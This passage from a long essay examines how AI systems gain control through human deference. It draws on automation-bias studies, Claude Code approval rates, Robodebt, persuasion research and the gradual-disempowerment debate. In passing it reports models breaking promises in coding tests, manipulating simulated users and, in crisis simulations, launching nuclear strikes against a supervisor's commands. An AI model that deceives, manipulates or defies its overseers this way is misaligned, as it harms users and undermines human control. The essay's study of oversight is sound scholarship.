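A maker controls the effects that it can notice and reverse in time. OpenAI began releasing its flattering model on a Thursday and began withdrawing it the following Monday, so it controlled that effect, though slightly late. Flattery is fairly easy to spot. If a model had instead manipulated 2% of its users, OpenAI would have had the same right to withdraw it but might not have noticed the manipulation.

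A model that follows its grader can give its maker more control, because the maker writes the grader, but only if the maker can recognise and score the behaviour it wants. With the right documents, the late o3 snapshot broke its promise only 9% of the time. For a decision like where to build a school, however, a grader could score only how good the plan looked. Højmark and colleagues also point out that it is unclear what would guide such a model's behaviour once no grader is present.

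By Chin and colleagues' definition, a system that causes an outcome is in control only if it sets goals and reaches them reliably, which includes adjusting when people resist. A forecaster that always printed 90% would not meet this definition. A forecaster that learned how readers reacted, and changed its forecasts whenever they became more sceptical so that the high-scoring outcome still happened, would meet much of it. It would resemble the Machines in Susan Calvin's theory, which allowed for disobedience in their next answers. The models in these experiments influenced simulated users and broke promises in coding tests, which is far less than steering a society in this way.

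There may also be nobody in control. If the newspaper's first guess happened to be 31%, its forecast would determine what happened to the bank, even though neither the newspaper nor the system was trying to cause a run. Each depositor would have had a good reason to withdraw. The original objection is right that people should answer for what their machines do, and the newspaper might well be liable for the losses, as Morris was for his program. But the objection is wrong that control must always belong to someone. An investigator looking only for a person who wanted the run would find nobody, and the system's accuracy would give the newspaper no reason to change it.

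## How AI can control outcomes through the people who operate it

Depositors can act on a forecast as soon as they read it, but in an organisation, someone with authority usually has to approve a system's output before it has any effect. Because that person could refuse, the system determines the outcome only if approval stops being a real check.

Suppose a model proposes a decision on each benefit claim, and an official approves or changes it. A proper check takes her ten minutes. If one proposal in 50 is wrong, she finds about one error per day of checking. If a better version is wrong only once in 1,000, finding one error takes about four working weeks. She will miss some errors anyway, because nothing in the file contradicts them. Her manager can see how many claims are waiting, but not how many approvals were mistaken. So she begins to skim, and later approves claims in batches. The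 model's proposals then become the decisions without proper review, although she can still refuse them.

An official can stop checking out of habit, without ever deciding, as the minister in Aghion and Tirole's model does, that checking isn't worth the effort. But this process can stop at any step, because some errors are obvious, some checks take seconds, and an official who expects to answer for a mistake may keep checking.

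### How often people approve what an agent proposes

Programmers who use AI agents can go through this process in an afternoon. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. A research firm therefore ran a separate study with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

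The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a change to its product. Since August, new sessions on several of its plans have by default sent the AI's commands to an automated check instead of to the user, so software now approves most of them.

Users were much more critical of plans, which Claude presents for approval before carrying them out, and rejected 39% of them. People may check more carefully when they are asked less often and more depends on the answer.

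Experience also changes how people supervise AI agents. According to Blockchain News, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of turns in which they interrupted it rose from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve its actions in advance. That can work well for mistakes that are visible while the agent is running, but not for those that appear later.

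### When professionals get bad advice, and when they ignore good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Some of the largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists graded correctly:

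| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version of ChatGPT's answers contained deliberate errors did significantly worse.

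Warnings can help people judge AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But the ratings came from three other language models, so they would give little protection against a mistake that all the models share.

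Doctors also leave good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, so it could hardly have been controlling the diagnoses of those who did.

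Judges have not been especially deferential either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Some American judges received a risk assessment when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and others did not. Those who received it followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they would probably have made many of the same decisions without it, and the two groups made errors at similar rates. In Virginia, where courts introduced risk scores for sentencing, the scores' influence on judges fell over time, whereas we would expect it to rise if judges behaved like the benefits official.

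The closest thing to a random-advice test in real cases took place at a selective American university. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two equally defensible models that scored applicants from 1 to 10, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The models disagreed about 14,305 of 19,545 applicants. Showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The true effect could therefore be zero, or it could be about one point, which is not trivial when only about 4% of these applicants got in. The officers clearly did not follow the score mechanically. They also had essays and letters to read, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention.

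Resisting a system's advice does not always improve decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the system was fair or biased. An early account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) says that they largely ignored the advice and decided according to their own prejudices, for example about nationality. They therefore failed to filter out the system's bias and added their own. Lee and colleagues note that judges in Kentucky overrode recommended bail decisions in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

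Oversight worked better in child protection. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which racial and social disparities in which families were investigated were smaller when staff used an algorithm than when they decided without it, and smaller than the algorithm would have produced alone.

These results are mixed partly because the studies tested different kinds of people. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four without it used experts doing familiar work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong advice on easy cases, after adjusting for other differences. The *International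 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment on another factor, effort, in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took more work.

Most of the field evidence concerns simple scores, which come without the supporting arguments a language model can give. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics where a statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that people obey AI. Deference seems most likely where the output looks like a finished answer, checking is laborious and the person has little other information. Organisations can create these conditions to save money.

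### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2016, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency used software to compare the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. When the two didn't match and the person gave no satisfactory explanation, the software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

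Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she received benefits. The software would assign her A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 mismatches a year, and the new system was soon sending about that many letters a week.

Officers could correct a debt if the person produced payslips, some of them years old, but no officer had to check the calculation before the agency demanded money. Early letters did not give the compliance team's telephone number. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal found the same in individual cases. The government did not appeal those decisions, so no court had to rule on the method, and the government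 kept using it.

The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, a local government worker, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded her case. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

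The Dutch tax authority selected childcare benefit claims for closer checks using a risk model that learned from past cases. For some years, one of the model's factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials who examined the selected claims could clear a family, but Amnesty International found that they weren't told why the model had marked a claim as risky, so they didn't know what suspicion to confirm or dismiss.

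The penalties came from officials' strict reading of the law, which required a parent who couldn't prove a small part of the childcare costs to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. A fraud team also targeted some families through their childcare agencies, without needing the model to select them. The software was therefore only one cause of the scandal, and nobody knows exactly how many families would have escaped without it.

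In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors disregarded the advice. Parents and their lawyers kept pursuing their cases, and journalists and two members of parliament eventually exposed what had happened. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

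These two cases are poor evidence that software can take control from a government. Neither system had an aim, and Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26. Australian ministers chose Robodebt because they expected it to save more than A$1 billion, and Dutch politicians had demanded a tougher approach to fraud. In both countries, people with authority could have stopped the harm years earlier, and some of them had received clear warnings.

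These cases are better evidence about checking for errors. Both systems shifted the work of finding them onto the people with the least time, money and information. Ofqual's grading formula lasted four days because hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them. Wrong debt notices reached one household at a time, so each family could believe the mistake was its own. The same arrangement could benefit a careless system as well as one with a harmful aim.

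### Advice in private conversations

People also consult AI about their own lives, where no colleague or tribunal reviews the result. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower a user:

- **Reality distortion.** The conversation could lead the user to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms a delusion.
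- **Value judgment distortion.** The user leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion.** The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

The researchers counted users as disempowered if they ended up with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that did not fit their own values. Deferring to Claude was not enough by itself. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm.

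Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe form, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people sent messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it.

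These rates are low, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The true figures could be higher or lower. The study covered one company's product and looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss a user who regretted the advice a month later. Another Claude model classified the conversations, although its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

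Users usually asked for this kind of help. They rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average, but gave lower ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values. This fits Williams and colleagues' finding that training on users' approval can reward manipulation. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the model had changed, the users had changed, or different users were leaving ratings.

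Political persuasion is easier to measure, because researchers can assign people to conversations at random. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. Both had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

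Later experiments compared AI persuasion with human persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), AI models moved views on immigration by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for human persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) extended the comparison to experts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI also changed behaviour, such as signing petitions.

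All this evidence comes from people who knew what the conversation was about. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested something closer to Lukes's hidden form of power. Its participants used an assistant for ordinary purposes while it subtly argued for or against a universal basic income. After eight weeks their views had hardly changed. A single open conversation about the subject, tested on 1,406 people, had ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion, moving views by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale.

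An eight-week study of one issue cannot rule out slower changes over years, but the result makes it less likely that an assistant could easily change a population's politics incidentally. AI seems to have much more influence when people ask it about a decision they are making, and politicians have begun to do that.

### One model in thousands of offices

Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* obtained records showing that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Sharma and colleagues note that British members of parliament also appear to use chatbots to write speeches.

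Nobody knows what these politicians would have said or done otherwise. A clearer example comes from Porto Alegre in Brazil, where the city council unanimously passed a law in 2023 about replacing stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it from a short prompt. By his account, the draft included a 30-day deadline for the city that he hadn't thought of. Every councillor who voted accepted a rule that came from the model, though they may well have thought it was a good one.

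Agencies use models to sort large numbers of cases. In 2025 a member of the US government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, wrote a program that used a language model to mark Department of Veterans Affairs contracts as unnecessary. It marked more than 2,000. ProPublica found that the program showed the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and that the model sometimes got a contract's value badly wrong. The department said its staff reviewed the marked contracts before cancelling any.

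If each office had its own adviser, their mistakes would partly cancel out. Suppose there are 1,000 benefits offices, and each adviser's slant raises or lowers its office's refusal rate by a typical amount (a standard deviation) of σ = 5 percentage points. If ρ is the correlation between any two advisers' slants and n is the number of offices, the typical shift in the national refusal rate is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

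If the advisers are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the national rate typically shifts by only 0.16 points. If all the offices use one model with the same slant, ρ is 1 and the shift is the full 5 points. If they use several models that share much of their training data, ρ might be 0.5, which gives a shift of about 3.5 points. The country's policy would change without any official becoming more deferential.

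An AI model can advise on thousands of decisions at once, which a human adviser can't do. Governments have long used laws and written guidance to coordinate their offices, but officials and the public can read these and argue about them. A developer can unknowingly change a model's slant with an update, as OpenAI did when it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

Uniform decisions are also one of the main reasons to use software. *Man and machine* describes a study of bail decisions which found that judges released defendants with an estimated 75% risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The researchers calculated that following an algorithm could have reduced such misconduct by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. A defendant's freedom should not depend on which judge is on duty. But when every office uses the same model, officials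 lose the chance to notice a shared mistake by comparing their decisions with those of a neighbouring office. Having officials decide a random sample of cases without the model would preserve some comparison.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's main legal remedy is Article 14 of its AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it.

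The rules for these uses will not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a law adopted in July postponed them, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028 to comply, and older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's article puts the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The company that supplies a system must enable the people overseeing it to be aware of automation bias. But the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, because that organisation decides how many cases each official handles and whether anyone has time to read them. The Act does require the organisation to appoint competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier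 fear that suppliers will treat displaying a notice as enough to meet their own duty. They also think the rule will be hard to enforce, because proving that an official relied too much on a system usually requires knowing the right decision.

Tests with planted errors could avoid that last difficulty. An agency could add invented claims with obviously wrong recommendations to its officials' normal work and count how many they caught, much as the study of Claude Code did with dangerous commands. Article 14 gives overseers the power to refuse, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to measure whether they use it. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment with hiring and lending professionals that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

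The article also covers less than its wording might suggest. A prime minister who asks a general chatbot for a second opinion on the budget is not using a system on the high-risk list. Robodebt's averaging might fall outside the Act, which isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The Dutch risk model would probably count as high-risk, and officials who could interpret its scores might have cleared more families. But those officials would still have had to apply the rule that made parents repay a whole year's benefit, because the rule came from the authority and the courts rather than the software.

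## The argument that institutions could slip from human direction step by step

In both Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, people outside the agency eventually forced it to change course. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove much of this outside pressure, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. A conference version of the paper is titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

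The argument has six premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, custom and consent.
2. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Competition punishes companies and countries that keep people in them anyway.
4. Votes and consumer choice then lose much of their force.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
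6. Eventually people can no longer reverse the result.

History and current data provide some evidence on premises 1 to 3. Premises 4 to 6 are mostly forecasts, though premise 4 has partial precedents.

### Christiano's measurable stand-ins

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar decline in "What failure looks like" (2019). He began by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.

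Christiano expected measurable goals to crowd out others because AI makes trial and error far more powerful. Organisations already use stand-ins for what they want, such as profits for the value a company provides, or complaints for how safe a neighbourhood is. At first the stand-in and the real goal improve together. A police force can reduce complaints by preventing crime, but it can also reduce them by giving people a false sense of security. People correct such measures when they notice the problem. Christiano thought the corrections would eventually become too complicated for people to make without AI, and that this AI would itself be pursuing some measurable goal.

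He expected protests, but thought they would be poorly directed. Educated people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, because most people would be getting richer, and countries that slowed down would fall behind.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, relay the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that people have relied on more and more proxy measures since the industrial revolution, and have pursued them harder, yet life has improved. This is good evidence that relying on proxies is compatible with progress, but weaker evidence about a future in which people no longer understand the measures well enough to correct them.

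Christiano also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them gain more. He was describing what might happen if developers failed to build AI that tries to do what people want. But Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if each system faithfully served the company or government that ran it.

### Hanson's objection

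The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that Christiano's fears don't fit what economists know about principals and agents. An agent can often keep some extra income, called an agency rent, because nobody sees everything it knows and does. Hanson thought it plausible that these rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If one agent earns 100 for its principal and keeps 10, and a better agent earns 1,000 and keeps 100, the principal gets 900 from the better agent instead of 90.

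Hanson pointed out that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. He doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with cleverer advisers, and he thought anyone who believed AI was radically different needed to show why.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Richard III deposed Edward V of England while serving as his official protector. In Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, the main administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that agents' disloyalty does little harm only where institutions or rivals can punish it. A commenter replied that such a list proves nothing unless advisers deposed children more often than they deposed adults.

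Carlier and Davidson searched for economic models in which the principal is less capable than the agent, and found only two papers. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows everything the agent could do. These models can't show that a much cleverer agent is safe. Hanson thought this criticism was too easy, since every theory makes assumptions that someone could question. Principal-agent theory is still useful for analysing the risks of today's AI agents, and Kolt (2026) uses it for this in *Governing AI Agents*, together with the law of agency.

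Christiano himself replied that Hanson had misunderstood the loss. He told Carlier and Davidson that AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms, unless there was a conflict, but that people also care about their share of influence over the future. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer while giving them a competitor.

Both men could be right, as an example shows. Suppose people own all wealth at first, it earns 10% a year, and AI agents keep a tenth of the returns they earn for people as their own. If all returns are reinvested, people's wealth grows by 9% a year and total wealth by 10%. After about 76 years, people would be roughly 700 times richer but would own only half of the total. AI systems can't own property under present law, so the agents' share would have to take another form. Carlier and Davidson suggest it could be computing power that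 a system uses for its own purposes.

Christiano concedes a good deal in his reply, because a smaller share of a much larger total is not obviously a catastrophe. Hanson's objection also does not address most of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, because it concerns how much a principal loses to its agent. A company that replaces its staff with AI may have an excellent agent, but the staff still lose their influence over the company.

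### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions stay roughly in line with human interests partly because they need people, and partly because of deliberate controls such as elections. An employer needs workers, who can resign, strike or tell a journalist what they have seen. A government needs people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. A culture also depends on people, since customs that ruin everyone who follows them tend to die out.

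*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that societies have served people on the whole, because people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. It doesn't claim that institutions are just, and it acknowledges that societies wage wars and cause pollution.

Historical evidence suggests that being needed by the state helps people gain a say in government. In 1918, after years of mass conscription, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to most women over 30. The old residence rules would have excluded many returning soldiers, which was hard to defend. But need was not the only cause of such reforms, since New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without a war.

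Pensioners and children are only a partial counterexample, because pensioners have working voters as allies, and children have parents and will later work themselves. People whose disabilities will always prevent them from working are a harder case for the argument. Many countries support them too, so law and sympathy evidently matter as well as need.

The first premise is therefore well supported if it means that needing people is one of several reasons institutions serve them. No society has tested whether law and sympathy would be enough without that need.

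### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against rapid replacement in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow process of organisations changing how they work to use those products. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

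The essay warns against judging adoption by the number of users. It cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Because most of them used it only occasionally, their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. As AI does more of the work, more jobs would consist of deciding what it should do and supervising it. Companies would have a commercial reason to keep control, since a system that often goes wrong is not worth buying. Engineers could add the protections they use elsewhere, such as automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what a program can access.

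AI has gained users faster than the comparison with electricity might suggest. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls it the fastest-spreading technology in history. But American productivity has not jumped, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect while organisations are still adapting. The main exception is programming, where AI already writes most of the new code at some leading companies.

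*Grounded Scaling* (2026) accepts that institutions slow adoption, but predicts that AI agents' success will rise sharply once reliable verification of their work passes a certain threshold. Programming, where computers can check work by running tests, may be an early example. The paper concedes that steady improvement without such a jump would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view instead.

The evidence on control is also mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count Claude Code's automated check as a safeguard that a company adopted for commercial reasons, but the check also shows that a company may respond to poor human supervision by having people supervise less.

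Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, but it doesn't refute an argument about gradual change. The main disagreement is whether people will remain better than AI at supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, while Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that work too. The second premise is therefore well supported for some tasks, but it is still a forecast for most human roles.

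### Whether rules could keep people in their roles

Kulveit and colleagues expect that a company that kept employing people when AI was cheaper would lose out to competitors. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that rejects its AI's advice and sees the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy. Christiano argued similarly in response to Hanson's example of the child monarch, saying that when the neighbouring kingdom gets much smarter advisers, the child has to rely more on advisers too in order to keep up.

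A law that binds every competitor can remove this pressure. Airlines compete hard on price and autopilots do much of the flying, but large passenger jets still carry two pilots because regulators require it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend rules that keep people involved, though they regard them as a stopgap. A country that enforces such rules puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals do not. Aviation has international standards, and an inspector can count the pilots, but it is much harder to check whether an official has thought about a decision she signed.

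The pressure is probably greatest between armed forces, where the slower side may lose a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists gradual disempowerment among the dangers of military AI. It describes an American strategy for linking all the armed services, whose three stages are "sense", "make sense" and "act". The strategy relies on AI mainly in the middle stage, to analyse incoming information faster than people can. Commanders would keep the right to give orders, but the AI's analysis would largely determine what they knew.

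Fujimoto and Benz also review experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. A later study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. These simulations show that relying on such models could be dangerous, but they don't show that armies will do so. A government that knew the danger might still rely on them if it expected its enemy to.

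Countries could agree to keep people in command, but they would need a way to verify compliance. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile. From the outside, the SS-20 looked the same as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show whether a general considered an order or merely approved it. Even verifiable agreements can lapse, as the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons did in February 2026.

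The pressure described in the third premise is real, but the two-pilot rule shows that regulation can withstand it. No one knows whether regulation could do so across most of an economy or between hostile states.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Household spending makes up about two-thirds of US gross domestic product, so companies have to care what people want. Suppose household spending doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, with companies buying most of the new output from one another. Households' share would fall to about 7%. People would consume twice as much, but a company could do well without selling them anything.

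Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar to happen to citizens. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, which gives the government a financial reason to keep people educated, healthy and employed. If it taxed AI companies' profits instead, schools and hospitals would no longer pay for themselves through citizens' taxes. A strike would not reduce the government's revenue much, and it would lose more if the AI companies left than if its citizens did.

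Automation could also remove the government's need for loyal soldiers and police. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Automated forces might not refuse such an order. People would still have the right to vote, but a government that ignored the result would face fewer consequences.

Oil states are a partial precedent, because they too can fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011, after following countries over much longer periods and finding that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more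 authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one.

Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change in revenue, which is encouraging for existing democracies. But its government still depends on Norwegians as workers, officials, soldiers and taxpayers. A state that ran on AI would need its people much less than any oil state does, so even Norway, the best precedent, is evidence only about the part of the forecast that concerns revenue.

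People might keep their influence if each had an AI system that faithfully represented them. It could read every bill, compare every product, negotiate with companies and warn its user about manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose developing such delegates, which would have to be capable enough to compete with the AI systems of companies and governments. A person with a good delegate wouldn't need to understand the whole economy, just as a client doesn't need to know the law as well as her lawyer.

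But a lawyer can do little for a client who has no rights and nothing to bargain with. If workers had nothing left to withhold, their delegates could not win concessions. Faithful delegates could also make the problem worse by serving each person separately. Every business owner's delegate might correctly advise replacing the staff, even if all the owners would rather live in a society where people had jobs.

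Delegates might help with this problem too, since they could negotiate agreements among millions of people that would be too expensive to arrange today. But the delegates' value would depend on whether people still had voting and property rights that others had to respect. The objection shows that people can keep their influence without understanding everything, but only if they secure those rights while they still have the power to.

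### Whether people would notice and act

A healthy government can restrain companies, and a healthy press can expose a government's misconduct. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these checks could fail together. Companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to influence elections and the media. AI-generated culture could change what people expect from politics, and governments that depend on those companies could write laws in their favour. Voters who want to tax AI profits might have to persuade politicians who rely on AI companies, through media the same companies control.

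In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that this account includes only processes that make the decline worse. People also organise, resist and change their minds, so one would expect serious conflict before a society lost control of its institutions. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they think is coming as well as to what has happened, so the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrived. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

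Jedlička draws part of his case from the history of weapons. The historian Alex Roland compared technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. Jedlička adds that those who want to go through may pay others to open it, as governments did with military research. These points weaken the idea that AI will develop in one fixed direction. They don't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička claims only that the future could unfold in more ways than the gradual accounts allow.

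A simple equation shows where the two sides disagree. Let L be the share of their influence that people have lost, from 0 to 1. Suppose that existing losses cause further losses at a rate a, and that people repair them at a rate b when they have all their influence. Repair gets weaker as their influence shrinks:

dL/dt = L[a − b(1 − L)]

If a is 3% a year and b is 5%, the threshold is L = 1 − a/b = 0.4. If people have lost less than 40% of their influence, they gradually recover it, but if they have lost more, they keep losing it until none is left. Jedlička in effect objects that Kulveit and colleagues set b at or near zero. They could answer that b may be large today and still be too weak later.

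Nobody has measured either rate, and a real society would not follow a neat formula. The scandals over Robodebt and Dutch childcare benefits show that b is not zero, and that repair can take years even when courts, journalists and elections all work. The fifth premise plausibly describes how the parts of a society affect each other, but its claim that the harmful effects would outweigh the resistance is still a forecast.

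### Policy myopia

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests one reason why resistance might come too late. The paper imagines a world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. "Policy myopia" is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower and more serious problems. Sahoo argues that it could make people lose control in three connected ways:

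- **Salience capture.** AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make dramatic events seem the most urgent. Governments then spend money on those events, even when they know that something else matters more.
- **Capacity cascade.** Experts in prevention leave or move to emergency work. After enough crises, the institution no longer has anyone who could plan ahead or challenge an AI system's recommendation.
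- **Value lock-in.** The AI systems continue to pursue the values that people gave them years earlier, while the people who could have revised those values have gone.

A flood agency could go through the first two steps without any AI. After each flood, it moves engineers from maintaining defences to emergency repairs. The neglected defences fail, causing more floods, and eventually nobody at the agency knows how to plan a new barrier. If an AI system then allocates the budget, the agency may not be able to tell whether the system's plan is sensible.

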